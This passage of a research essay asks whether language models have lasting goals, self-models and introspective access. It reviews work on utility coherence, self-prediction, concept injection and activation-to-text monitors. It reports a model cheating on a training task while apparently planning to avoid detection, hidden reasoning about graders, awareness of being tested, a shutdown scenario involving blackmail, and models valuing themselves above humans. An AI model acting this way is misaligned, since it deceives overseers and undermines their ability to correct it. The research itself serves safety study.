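The argument depends heavily on how much future the system has to consider. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 per cent of its tasks. It can spend ten task slots on improving itself, during which it completes nothing, and afterwards succeeds at 80 per cent. With *T* slots ahead, it expects 0.6*T* successes if it just keeps working and 0.8(*T* − 10) if it improves first. The second number is larger only when

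$$0.8(T-10)>0.6\,T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T>40$$

With 20 slots left, self-improvement reduces the expected successes from 12 to 8. With 100 left, it raises them from 60 to 72.

The agent's goal also has to last. Suppose there is no fixed end, but after every slot there is some chance that the work stops or someone gives the agent a different goal. The investment is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting through the ten slots is above 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent, which means a risk of less than about 2.8 per cent per slot. The upgrade may also be risky. With 100 slots left, the agent should refuse it if the chance of losing its goal altogether in the upgrade is more than one in six.

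An agent also won't make these calculations unless it represents itself as something it can change. "Almost any goal" is therefore too broad. The argument applies to agents with lasting goals, long horizons and enough self-knowledge to see their own code or weights as something they could improve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't obviously produce such agents. If a model receives a separate score for each task and starts the next with an empty context, preparing for later tasks doesn't raise its current score. Long tasks are more likely to produce them, because early preparation can help later in the same task. For example, an agent that has to convert 500 files does well to write a script first. This is the same kind of investment as the ten slots, though it improves the agent's tools rather than the agent itself. A network might generalise from many such cases to investing in its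 own abilities whenever there is time. As with the red doors, its training score wouldn't show whether it had.

### A predicted character or an agent

Many critics doubt that a language model has goals of its own. They think it predicts what some character would write, and that any goals in the text belong to the character. Marks and colleagues defend a version of this view in which pretraining teaches the model to simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

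Their best evidence comes from the odd ways in which training generalises. A model trained to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests also starts to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broader effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious in other ways, while someone who writes bad code on request is just being helpful. Training seems to have changed the model's estimate of what sort of character it is writing. In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is common in stories about dangerous AI.

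This weakens Omohundro's argument but doesn't remove the danger that worried him. If the goals come from the character, a drive to self-improve needn't follow from every goal, but it could appear whenever the character would plausibly think that way. Models are trained on many stories about machines that remake themselves, which could make such a character plausible.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a model's goals belong to the Assistant character. At one extreme, the network could be a neutral simulator in which only the Assistant has goals, and at the other, an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In an intermediate case they describe, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no single character cared about it.

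One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes in a user's voice. The prompt was an unfinished message in which a user said a coin toss would decide the model's task. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias appeared across many versions of the test. The base model usually gave each result about half the time, so post-training had apparently shifted the prediction towards the result the Assistant would prefer.

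Such a bias is only an error in a finished document, but it matters more when a prediction can make itself true. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay on how prediction could amount to agency, uses this possibility to define goals. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is something the predictor considers probable *and* dependent on its own actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because, although probable, it doesn't depend on the predictor. On this account, a system can have goals without a reward function if its outputs have effects and it has learned to predict them. The outputs of a language model in a scaffold do have effects, and the model has learned to predict them to some degree.

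The account works best for goals that span the next few minutes. Few Olympic champions expected a medal when they took up their sport, so their goal was not a belief they considered probable. The essay acknowledges this gap and suggests that a long-term goal may be a stubborn bias towards one belief, to which the others adapt. It does not yet have a full theory of such biases, which the 40-task example requires. The essay also cites an experiment in which an AI system had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Giving the system a different description of itself changed its choices about as much as giving it a different goal, which suggests that current models' goals depend a good deal on the prompt.

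### Whether trained models have stable preferences

The strongest evidence for lasting preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave every outcome *x* an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

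$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where the left side is the probability of choosing *x* over *y* and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If *x* is worth 1, *y* is worth 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The better one set of values fits all the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference were decided by a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form cycles; in the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Some of the resulting values were ones no developer would have chosen, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans.

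Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a fixed list of options is too easy a test. They took 100 of the statements and tested seven versions of each, ranked from weakest to strongest. A statement about a new medicine might range from relieving a symptom to curing the disease. A model that prefers the medicine to some other outcome should prefer a stronger version at least as often. With reasoning switched off, the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed this rule across all seven versions in only 41 per cent of comparisons. Reasoning raised that to 59 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54 and 74 per cent. The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as failure, and it relies on rankings that other AI models wrote and checked. Even so, the results do not support the idea that coherence simply grows with scale.

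The evidence is weaker for the preferences that matter most to Omohundro's argument. The kind of robot he describes should very consistently prefer not to be deleted. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, restrictions on their abilities and similar matters. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five showed meaningfully coherent preferences.

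Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences motivate their work. Seven models first ranked outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries, and the fitted rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

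The models could have done better work. When the prompt simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. A model's ranking of outcomes can therefore be real and stable as a pattern of answers and still not affect what it does. The prospect of funding something plainly harmful did make the models' work worse, perhaps because post-training had directly targeted aversion to harm.

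Models that choose their own goals don't look much like open-ended self-improvers either. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models chose which goals to pursue. People explored and gradually learned to achieve a variety of goals. Most of the models found one solution and kept exploiting it, or performed surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model behaved similarly.

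On this evidence, training has not yet given language models the kind of lasting private goal that Omohundro's argument assumes. But a goal can last without being in the weights, because a scaffold can store it in a file and put it back in the prompt at every step, over far more than 40 tasks. That goal can be to improve the agent's own code. The developer then supplies both the lasting goal and the long horizon, and the system only needs to know enough about itself to see what it could change.

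## What models know about themselves and their situation

A system that sets out to improve itself has to identify something about itself to improve. Next-token loss does not explicitly reward learning such information. One argument is that any general predictive learner will still acquire it once its own actions affect what it has to predict. The counterargument is that language models learn from human writing, which teaches them to sound introspective without being so. Which argument applies depends on how the model is trained.

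### When training rewards a self-model

A camera's software can be trained to predict the camera's next picture. If the camera is fixed to a wall, every change in the picture comes from the street outside, so the software only needs to model the street. If the camera instead sits on a motor, and a controller inside it decides whether to turn left or right, the next picture also depends on that decision. When both directions are equally likely and the software has no information about the controller, each turn adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to its loss. Software that also models the controller avoids this extra loss. Training therefore favors modeling part of the camera itself as well as the street, because both improve prediction.

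The argument covers anything that acts and learns to predict, including animals. A social animal would need a richer self-model, because others in its group predict what it will do and react to it. But rewarding a self-model doesn't guarantee that the system will learn one, and the self-model may be trivial. If the controller alternates between left and right, remembering the last turn is enough to predict the next one.

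A language model in pretraining is like a fixed camera, because its predictions can't change the text it observes. That text contains a lot of introspection, but by humans. Suppose a forum post begins "When I try to picture my grandmother's kitchen, I". The likely next words depend on what people see in their mind's eye, or at least on what they report seeing. Because "I" in these texts almost never refers to the network, even a network that could detect its own states would predict badly if it described them here. Training therefore rewards a good imitation of a person introspecting.

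The counterargument is weaker where human and machine processing are alike, since the network's own states would then be useful evidence about what a person would write. Some training text is also about language models, including research papers, news about AI companies and conversations with earlier chatbots. Knowing how developers build, train and test such systems helps a model predict this text. During pretraining, the model learns these facts as it learns facts about any other subject, but it can later apply them to itself.

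One might expect a stronger pressure once a model trains on text it has written itself. With plain next-token loss there is none on average. If the model samples a text *x* from its own probabilities, the expected change to its weights is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_x p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0$$

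A model can't get better at predicting its own samples, because its predictions are what produce them. Formally, this follows from the fact that the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1. Training can only push the model to model itself if the task depends on its outputs in some other way, such as predicting what will happen when someone runs the code it wrote.

Reinforcement learning supplies such a task, because the score depends on what the model does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and using a calculator, which is always right, deducts 0.1. Without the calculator, the model is always right on half of its problems and right 40 per cent of the time on the other half. It averages 0.7 points if it never uses the calculator, 0.9 if it always does, and 0.95 if it uses it only on the problems it finds hard. Information about its own abilities therefore adds 0.05 points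 per problem. However, the model might gain those points with a rule such as "use the calculator for numbers with more than four digits", which doesn't refer to the model. Rewarding a model for its own actions favours behaviour that suits its abilities, but a self-model is only one way to produce that behaviour.

### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). They asked models to predict a property of their own answer to a hypothetical request, such as its second character if they were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation they gave the model the list itself, and if it continued with "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked for a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself by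 ignoring the hypothetical and continuing the list. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

At first the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of tasks not included in that training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

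This improvement doesn't show privileged access, because another model could have learned as much about the first model's habits from the same examples. The researchers therefore trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6 per cent. Greater general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A shortage of examples doesn't explain them either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

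Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in self-prediction. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

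One proposed explanation for how models predict their own answers is that they simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model may compute "Fuji" in earlier layers and then pick out the "u" in later ones. Only the model can run its own computation, so this would count as privileged access. But the model needn't represent the answer as its *own*, just as a person who wonders whether they would call a tomato a fruit can simply decide whether a tomato is a fruit. Self-simulation would also explain why models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they would have to simulate a long passage before giving a one-word reply.

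### The near-twin test

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object to the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama on the grounds that a model might predict itself better than a different model does because its general sense of what is likely resembles its own behaviour. Similarly, a Glaswegian can often guess what another Glaswegian will say better than a Texan can, without any access to the other person's mind. A fairer comparison is between a model and another that is nearly identical to it.

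They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

If the model finds the grammatical sentence 20 times more probable, the difference in log probability is about 3. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one reply over the other. If a model introspects, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

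Models did well on both versions of the task, but the two sets of judgements agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The more similar two models were, the better one model's replies predicted the other's probabilities. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's. The researchers reached the same conclusion in a second experiment, which tested models on which of two words better continues a text.

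Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and the models Binder and colleagues used also did poorly before such training, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones. But they show that when a model predicts its own behaviour better than an unrelated model does, that is weak evidence of introspection. The same objection arguably applies to the experiment with changed behaviour, because the retrained GPT-4o was more similar to itself than to the original GPT-4o.

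Tests that ask models to report their own temperature show how easily a report can look introspective. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software around a model picks unlikely words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later experiments traced such reports to the style of the text. Whatever the real setting, a model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged their own temperature no better than a random baseline or than other models did.

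### A broader benchmark

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, test a broader range of skills than predicting a single character. Their nine kinds of question include whether changing the prompt would change the model's answer, how likely the model is to be right, and which part of a prompt affects its answer most. They check each reply against what the same model does when it receives the prompt several times.

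High accuracy can be misleading here. If edits change a model's answers only 5 per cent of the time, it can score 95 per cent by always replying that nothing will change. The researchers therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only overall frequencies and ignores the particular question:

$$\text{skill}=\text{score}-\text{score of the dummy predictor}$$

Skill can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model does no better than the dummy. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147. More capable models didn't reliably have higher skill, and some smaller models did better than several of the strongest ones on the question of whether an edit would change the answer.

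Models can make basic mistakes about what affects their own answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked beforehand, both had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 a word problem followed by an instruction to give a number smaller than the correct one. The model ignored the instruction in all five attempts, yet when asked which part of the prompt affected its answer most, it chose that instruction. It seems to have based this choice on how a model would plausibly respond to such a prompt, rather than on its own behaviour.

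Self-modelling can improve with practice. The researchers generated training questions from about 100 other datasets, ran each model to find out what it really did, and rewarded accurate self-predictions. Skill rose in all three of the model families they trained. Reinforcement learning on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer robustly. This fits the argument about pressure. Self-prediction improves when a reward depends on it, and ordinary training offers few such rewards. (Base models scored much worse than their post-trained versions, but many of their replies weren't in the required format, so that comparison reveals little about what pretraining teaches.)

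The models did not consistently gain privileged access. When Llama and Qwen models learned to predict both themselves and each other, Qwen could outperform Llama even at predicting Llama. The one exception was that Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an own-model advantage in estimating how often an edit would change an answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that a model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. However, most of these trained models are small, and Binder and colleagues found the clearest advantages in larger ones.

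A system may not need privileged access to itself to improve itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models predict their own results on various evaluations. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the evaluation, 0.19 when they could read a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted their results with a correlation of 0.28 using the same behavioural record. All these correlations are low, but they suggest that a system looking for its own weaknesses should keep good logs and study them as an outsider would. Human engineers do roughly the same, and a scaffold can store such logs without any new ability in the network.

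### Habits that nobody described to the model

The experiments so far asked models about particular answers, while Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) asked about general tendencies. They fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, such as always choosing the riskier option. The training examples showed choices but never trained the model to describe them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that when the researchers asked a model trained on risky choices to describe its attitude when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Song and colleagues cite another case from Betley's work, in which a model trained to write insecure code stated that its code is insecure.

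The model couldn't have worked this out by reading its own choices, because they weren't in the prompt. Its description must have depended on something that training had changed in its parameters. In later work, models gave more precise descriptions. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, like those a house buyer might give to price, garden size and distance from work. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing any of their choices, and further training improved the reports.

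*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models need privileged access to their own internals to describe their own tendencies. A simpler explanation is that a single cause produces both the choices and the description. Fine-tuning might strengthen a representation that roughly means "the assistant likes risk". That representation would make a risky choice more likely when the prompt describes a lottery, and the word "risk-seeking" more likely when the prompt asks for a self-description, without the model having to inspect anything. Similarly, a base model that has learned about a reckless fictional detective could use the same knowledge to write both his decisions and his account of himself. This explanation fits the view of Marks and colleagues that fine-tuning changes which character a model is playing.

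*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. A single rank-1 adapter was enough. An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed, and a rank-1 adapter changes a matrix of weights *W* in the simplest possible way:

$$W'=W+b\,a^{\top}$$

Here *a* and *b* are two lists of numbers. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but the adapter adds only 8,192 numbers. The researchers could also recover the full behavioural effect by adding one fixed vector to the network's activations. They found that the representations were specific to one domain rather than part of a general faculty of self-knowledge.

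Such a small change is unlikely to have taught the model a new mechanism of self-inspection along with the habit. The network may already have had such a mechanism, and the adapter gave it something to detect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* favours this explanation for a similar result with a single added vector. But a shared cause explains the same result with fewer assumptions. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers need to manipulate an internal state and test whether the model can report it as its own. They try to do this with concept injection, adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model.

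Whichever explanation is right, the models acquired usable information about their own tendencies from training that didn't reward them for describing themselves, so the pressure argument doesn't predict this result. The information was a by-product of representing a habit in a general form that other parts of the network could use.

### Knowing that one is a model, and that one is being tested

Situational awareness doesn't require privileged access, since a model's training text contains much of the necessary information. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues assembled the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tested models on many kinds of questions about themselves. One task was to state how many tokens a short string contains. Models process text as tokens, but their training text rarely mentions where one token ends and the next begins. GPT-4 did best, with 12 per cent accuracy on strings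 of 3 to 20 tokens. In another task, models had to identify which part of a passage they had written and which part a human had written. Many did no better than guessing, but some were clearly above chance.

Those results concern models several generations old and are now mainly of historical interest. The failure at counting tokens still shows that a model can be central to a process without being able to report that process's most basic features. Binder and colleagues also tested their self-prediction models on this dataset and found no consistent improvement on tasks unlike those in training, which is further evidence that self-knowledge in these models consists of separate abilities.

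By 2026 researchers were paying more attention to whether models notice that they are in an evaluation. Models sometimes write down this suspicion in their reasoning. To look for suspicions that they don't write down, Anthropic's researchers developed a way of turning activations into readable text, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a short explanation *z*. The second receives only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error of the round trip:

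$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

AR is the copy that rebuilds the activation. The objective doesn't require *z* to be true or even readable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) kept the explanations readable by first training both copies on summaries of text and by penalising large departures from that starting point. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

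In one simulated scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers compromising information about the engineer. In some runs, the model neither attempted blackmail nor mentioned a test, but the explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, explanations showed signs of evaluation awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never expressed it. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data.

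These percentages are estimates from an imperfect method. The explanations sometimes contain false details, such as a phrase about a white jacket absent from the original text, and nobody can check a claim about a model's suspicions against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the measure changed as expected. It was higher in evaluations than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. They also showed that the explanations can correspond to something that affects behaviour. When an explanation indicated that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced its rabbit references with mouse ones, converted the change back into activations and added it to the running model. In about half the attempts, this steered the model away from "rabbit", most often to "mouse" or "house".

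The large gap between tests and real use is good evidence that the models represent the difference between the two. It isn't evidence of introspection, because a person reading the same transcripts might also notice an implausibly convenient secret about an engineer. SWE-bench Verified is public, so models may well have learned about it from their training text.

### Reasoning about how training scores an answer

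A model that suspects it is in training may then consider how its answer will be scored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to training records of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the resulting explanations showed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. In one case Anthropic describes, the model cheated on a training task, and the explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection.

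Such reasoning doesn't require the lasting private goal that Omohundro assumes. The model needs to recognise that something will probably grade its answer, know in general how graders work, and apply that knowledge to its present choice. It gets the general knowledge from text about machine learning, and reinforcement learning can reward it for using that knowledge. Neither process requires a special faculty of self-awareness. The missing-step objection therefore looks weak for this kind of self-knowledge, because abilities that develop gradually seem to be enough together.

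It is harder to establish how much such reasoning affects what a model does. In a simple artificial test with Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation and converted the edit into activations, which changed the responses the model expected to earn a reward. The test doesn't show how often such expectations guide a model's choices in ordinary training.

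## Whether models can detect their own internal states

In concept injection, an experimenter puts a known state into the network and can then compare the model's report with it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised this test in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes his use of it on nine Claude models.

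### How concept injection works

Lindsey first needed the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it began to reply. Much of this recording had nothing to do with bread, because the model was also representing the fact that someone had asked it for information. He removed the shared part by subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words:

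$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

He then ran the model on a new prompt and added this concept vector to the activations *h* at the same layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here α is the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three activations. If they are (5, 2, 1) for bread and (1, 2, 3) on average for other words, the concept vector is their difference, (4, 0, −2), and an injection at strength 2 adds (8, 0, −4) to the layer's activations. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

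The new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies.

Control trials use the same prompt without an injection, to catch models that claim to detect something every time. The released Claude models made no false claims in 100 control trials, so their true rate of false claims could still be as high as about 3 per cent. An injection might also push a model towards "yes" whatever the question, so Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is no. The model didn't say yes any more often than it did without them.

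### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey requires a model's self-report to meet four criteria to count as introspective awareness. Two of them are accuracy, which means the report is true, and grounding, which means the report depends causally on the state it describes, as a battery gauge's reading depends on the charge.

Internality requires that a model's internal state affect its report through a path inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If the concept "ocean" is strongly injected into a model, the model may mention the sea in every sentence and then conclude from those sentences that it is thinking about the sea. This doesn't meet the requirement, because anyone reading the transcript could conclude the same.

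The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to meet. Lindsey requires the model to have an internal representation of the state *as* a state, something like "a thought about love", before or during its report. Suppose an injection makes a model likely to say "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the injection supplies "love" as the next word. The answer is correct, but the model hadn't recognised anything about itself before it said the word.

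He did not test this criterion directly, which he calls an important limitation. His indirect evidence comes from the wording of the question. A tendency to say "love" can easily produce the word "love", but it would not obviously produce "yes" when the model is asked whether an unexpected thought is present. Answering "yes" seems to require an intermediate step, even if that step only detects that something is out of place.

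### What Lindsey found

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. With the concept injected about two thirds of the way through the network and at the best strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. To succeed, it had to reply coherently, say, before mentioning the concept, that it detected a thought, and name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has not yet written the word can't be inferring the injection from its own text. Opus 4.1 was best at abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal".

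Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The injection had clearly affected its words without leading to a correct report. Very strong injections overwhelmed the model. After one of "vegetables", it responded that fruits and vegetables are good for it.

Lindsey tested whether models claim to detect a thought only as a way to bring up the injected concept. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. But the ability depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of positive replies from 20 to 42 per cent, but just two of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

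Another experiment tested whether models use information about their earlier states without being told about injection. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the forced reply, did not have this effect.

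The model, then, judges whether it meant a word partly from what it had computed before the word appeared, not just from the text of the conversation. This is better evidence of a useful ability than the first experiment, because Claude models routinely have to deal with users who insert words into their responses. But the mechanism could be quite narrow, since it would be enough to compare the word that appeared with the word the network had been about to predict. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, which counts against a single faculty of introspection.

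Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He asked them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with that word's concept vector. The match was closer when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was usually above the baseline for random words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word faded before the last layer, so it did not push the model towards writing about aquariums. Lindsey grants that this control may not require introspective awareness, since a system can adjust a state without being able to report it.

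### Noticing an anomaly and guessing its content

In the first experiment, a successful model both noticed an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that these abilities come from different mechanisms and that only the noticing is introspective. They repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts and tens of thousands of trials. Counting only usable replies, Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections and Llama up to 31.7 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither falsely reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 per cent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

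Their wrong guesses are the most revealing part. A model with partial access to an injected "violin" should sometimes guess "cello" or "music". Instead, Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8 per cent of the cases where it named a specific wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even without the apples, Qwen's guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. (Lindsey had seen a hint of this. When a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals falsely claimed to detect a thought, "apple" and "elephant" were its most common answers.)

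On this account, the model names the injected word correctly because the injection continues during its reply and makes that word more likely, as it would in a conversation about something else. This is the "love" problem again, and here it affects the half of Lindsey's result that looked most impressive.

Lederman and Mahowald tested the idea by trying to change one ability without the other. They replaced the model's "Ok", which acknowledges the instructions in the original prompt, with the name of the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. At the layer where this helped naming most, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. The largest gain in detection was smaller, from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent. The odd word alone caused no false claims on control trials, so the models weren't merely reacting to a strange transcript. In another experiment,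 they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply, and correct naming dropped sharply. Correct names also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones, which is expected if the injection takes time to overcome the default guess.

The controls for detection itself are less reassuring than a false-positive rate of zero suggests. While injecting concepts, the researchers asked Qwen questions that resembled the original one but whose correct answer was plainly no. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lindsey's unrelated questions could not have revealed this bias, because it appears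 only when a question resembles the one about injected thoughts. At the best layers, though, Qwen said yes to the real question more often than to any of the false ones, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection is real.

### An unusual state or an altered one

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so success can't show which of the two a model is reporting. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its activations directly. A model that can recognise tampering should treat these trials differently from injections. Four open models often mistook them for injections, even when told to distinguish the two.

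This weakens any claim that the models know someone has interfered with them. It is less of a problem for Lindsey's definition, which allows a model to recognize only one property of its internal state, such as being unusual in its context. If a prompt puts a model into an unusual state, the model is still correct to report something unusual. Lindsey also injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. Opus 4.1 could often name the injected word when asked for its thoughts, and could also copy the sentence exactly when asked to, so that model, at least, did not simply mistake the injection for text it had read. Singh and colleagues could not test Opus 4.1 in their new condition because only Anthropic can inject anything into its activations.

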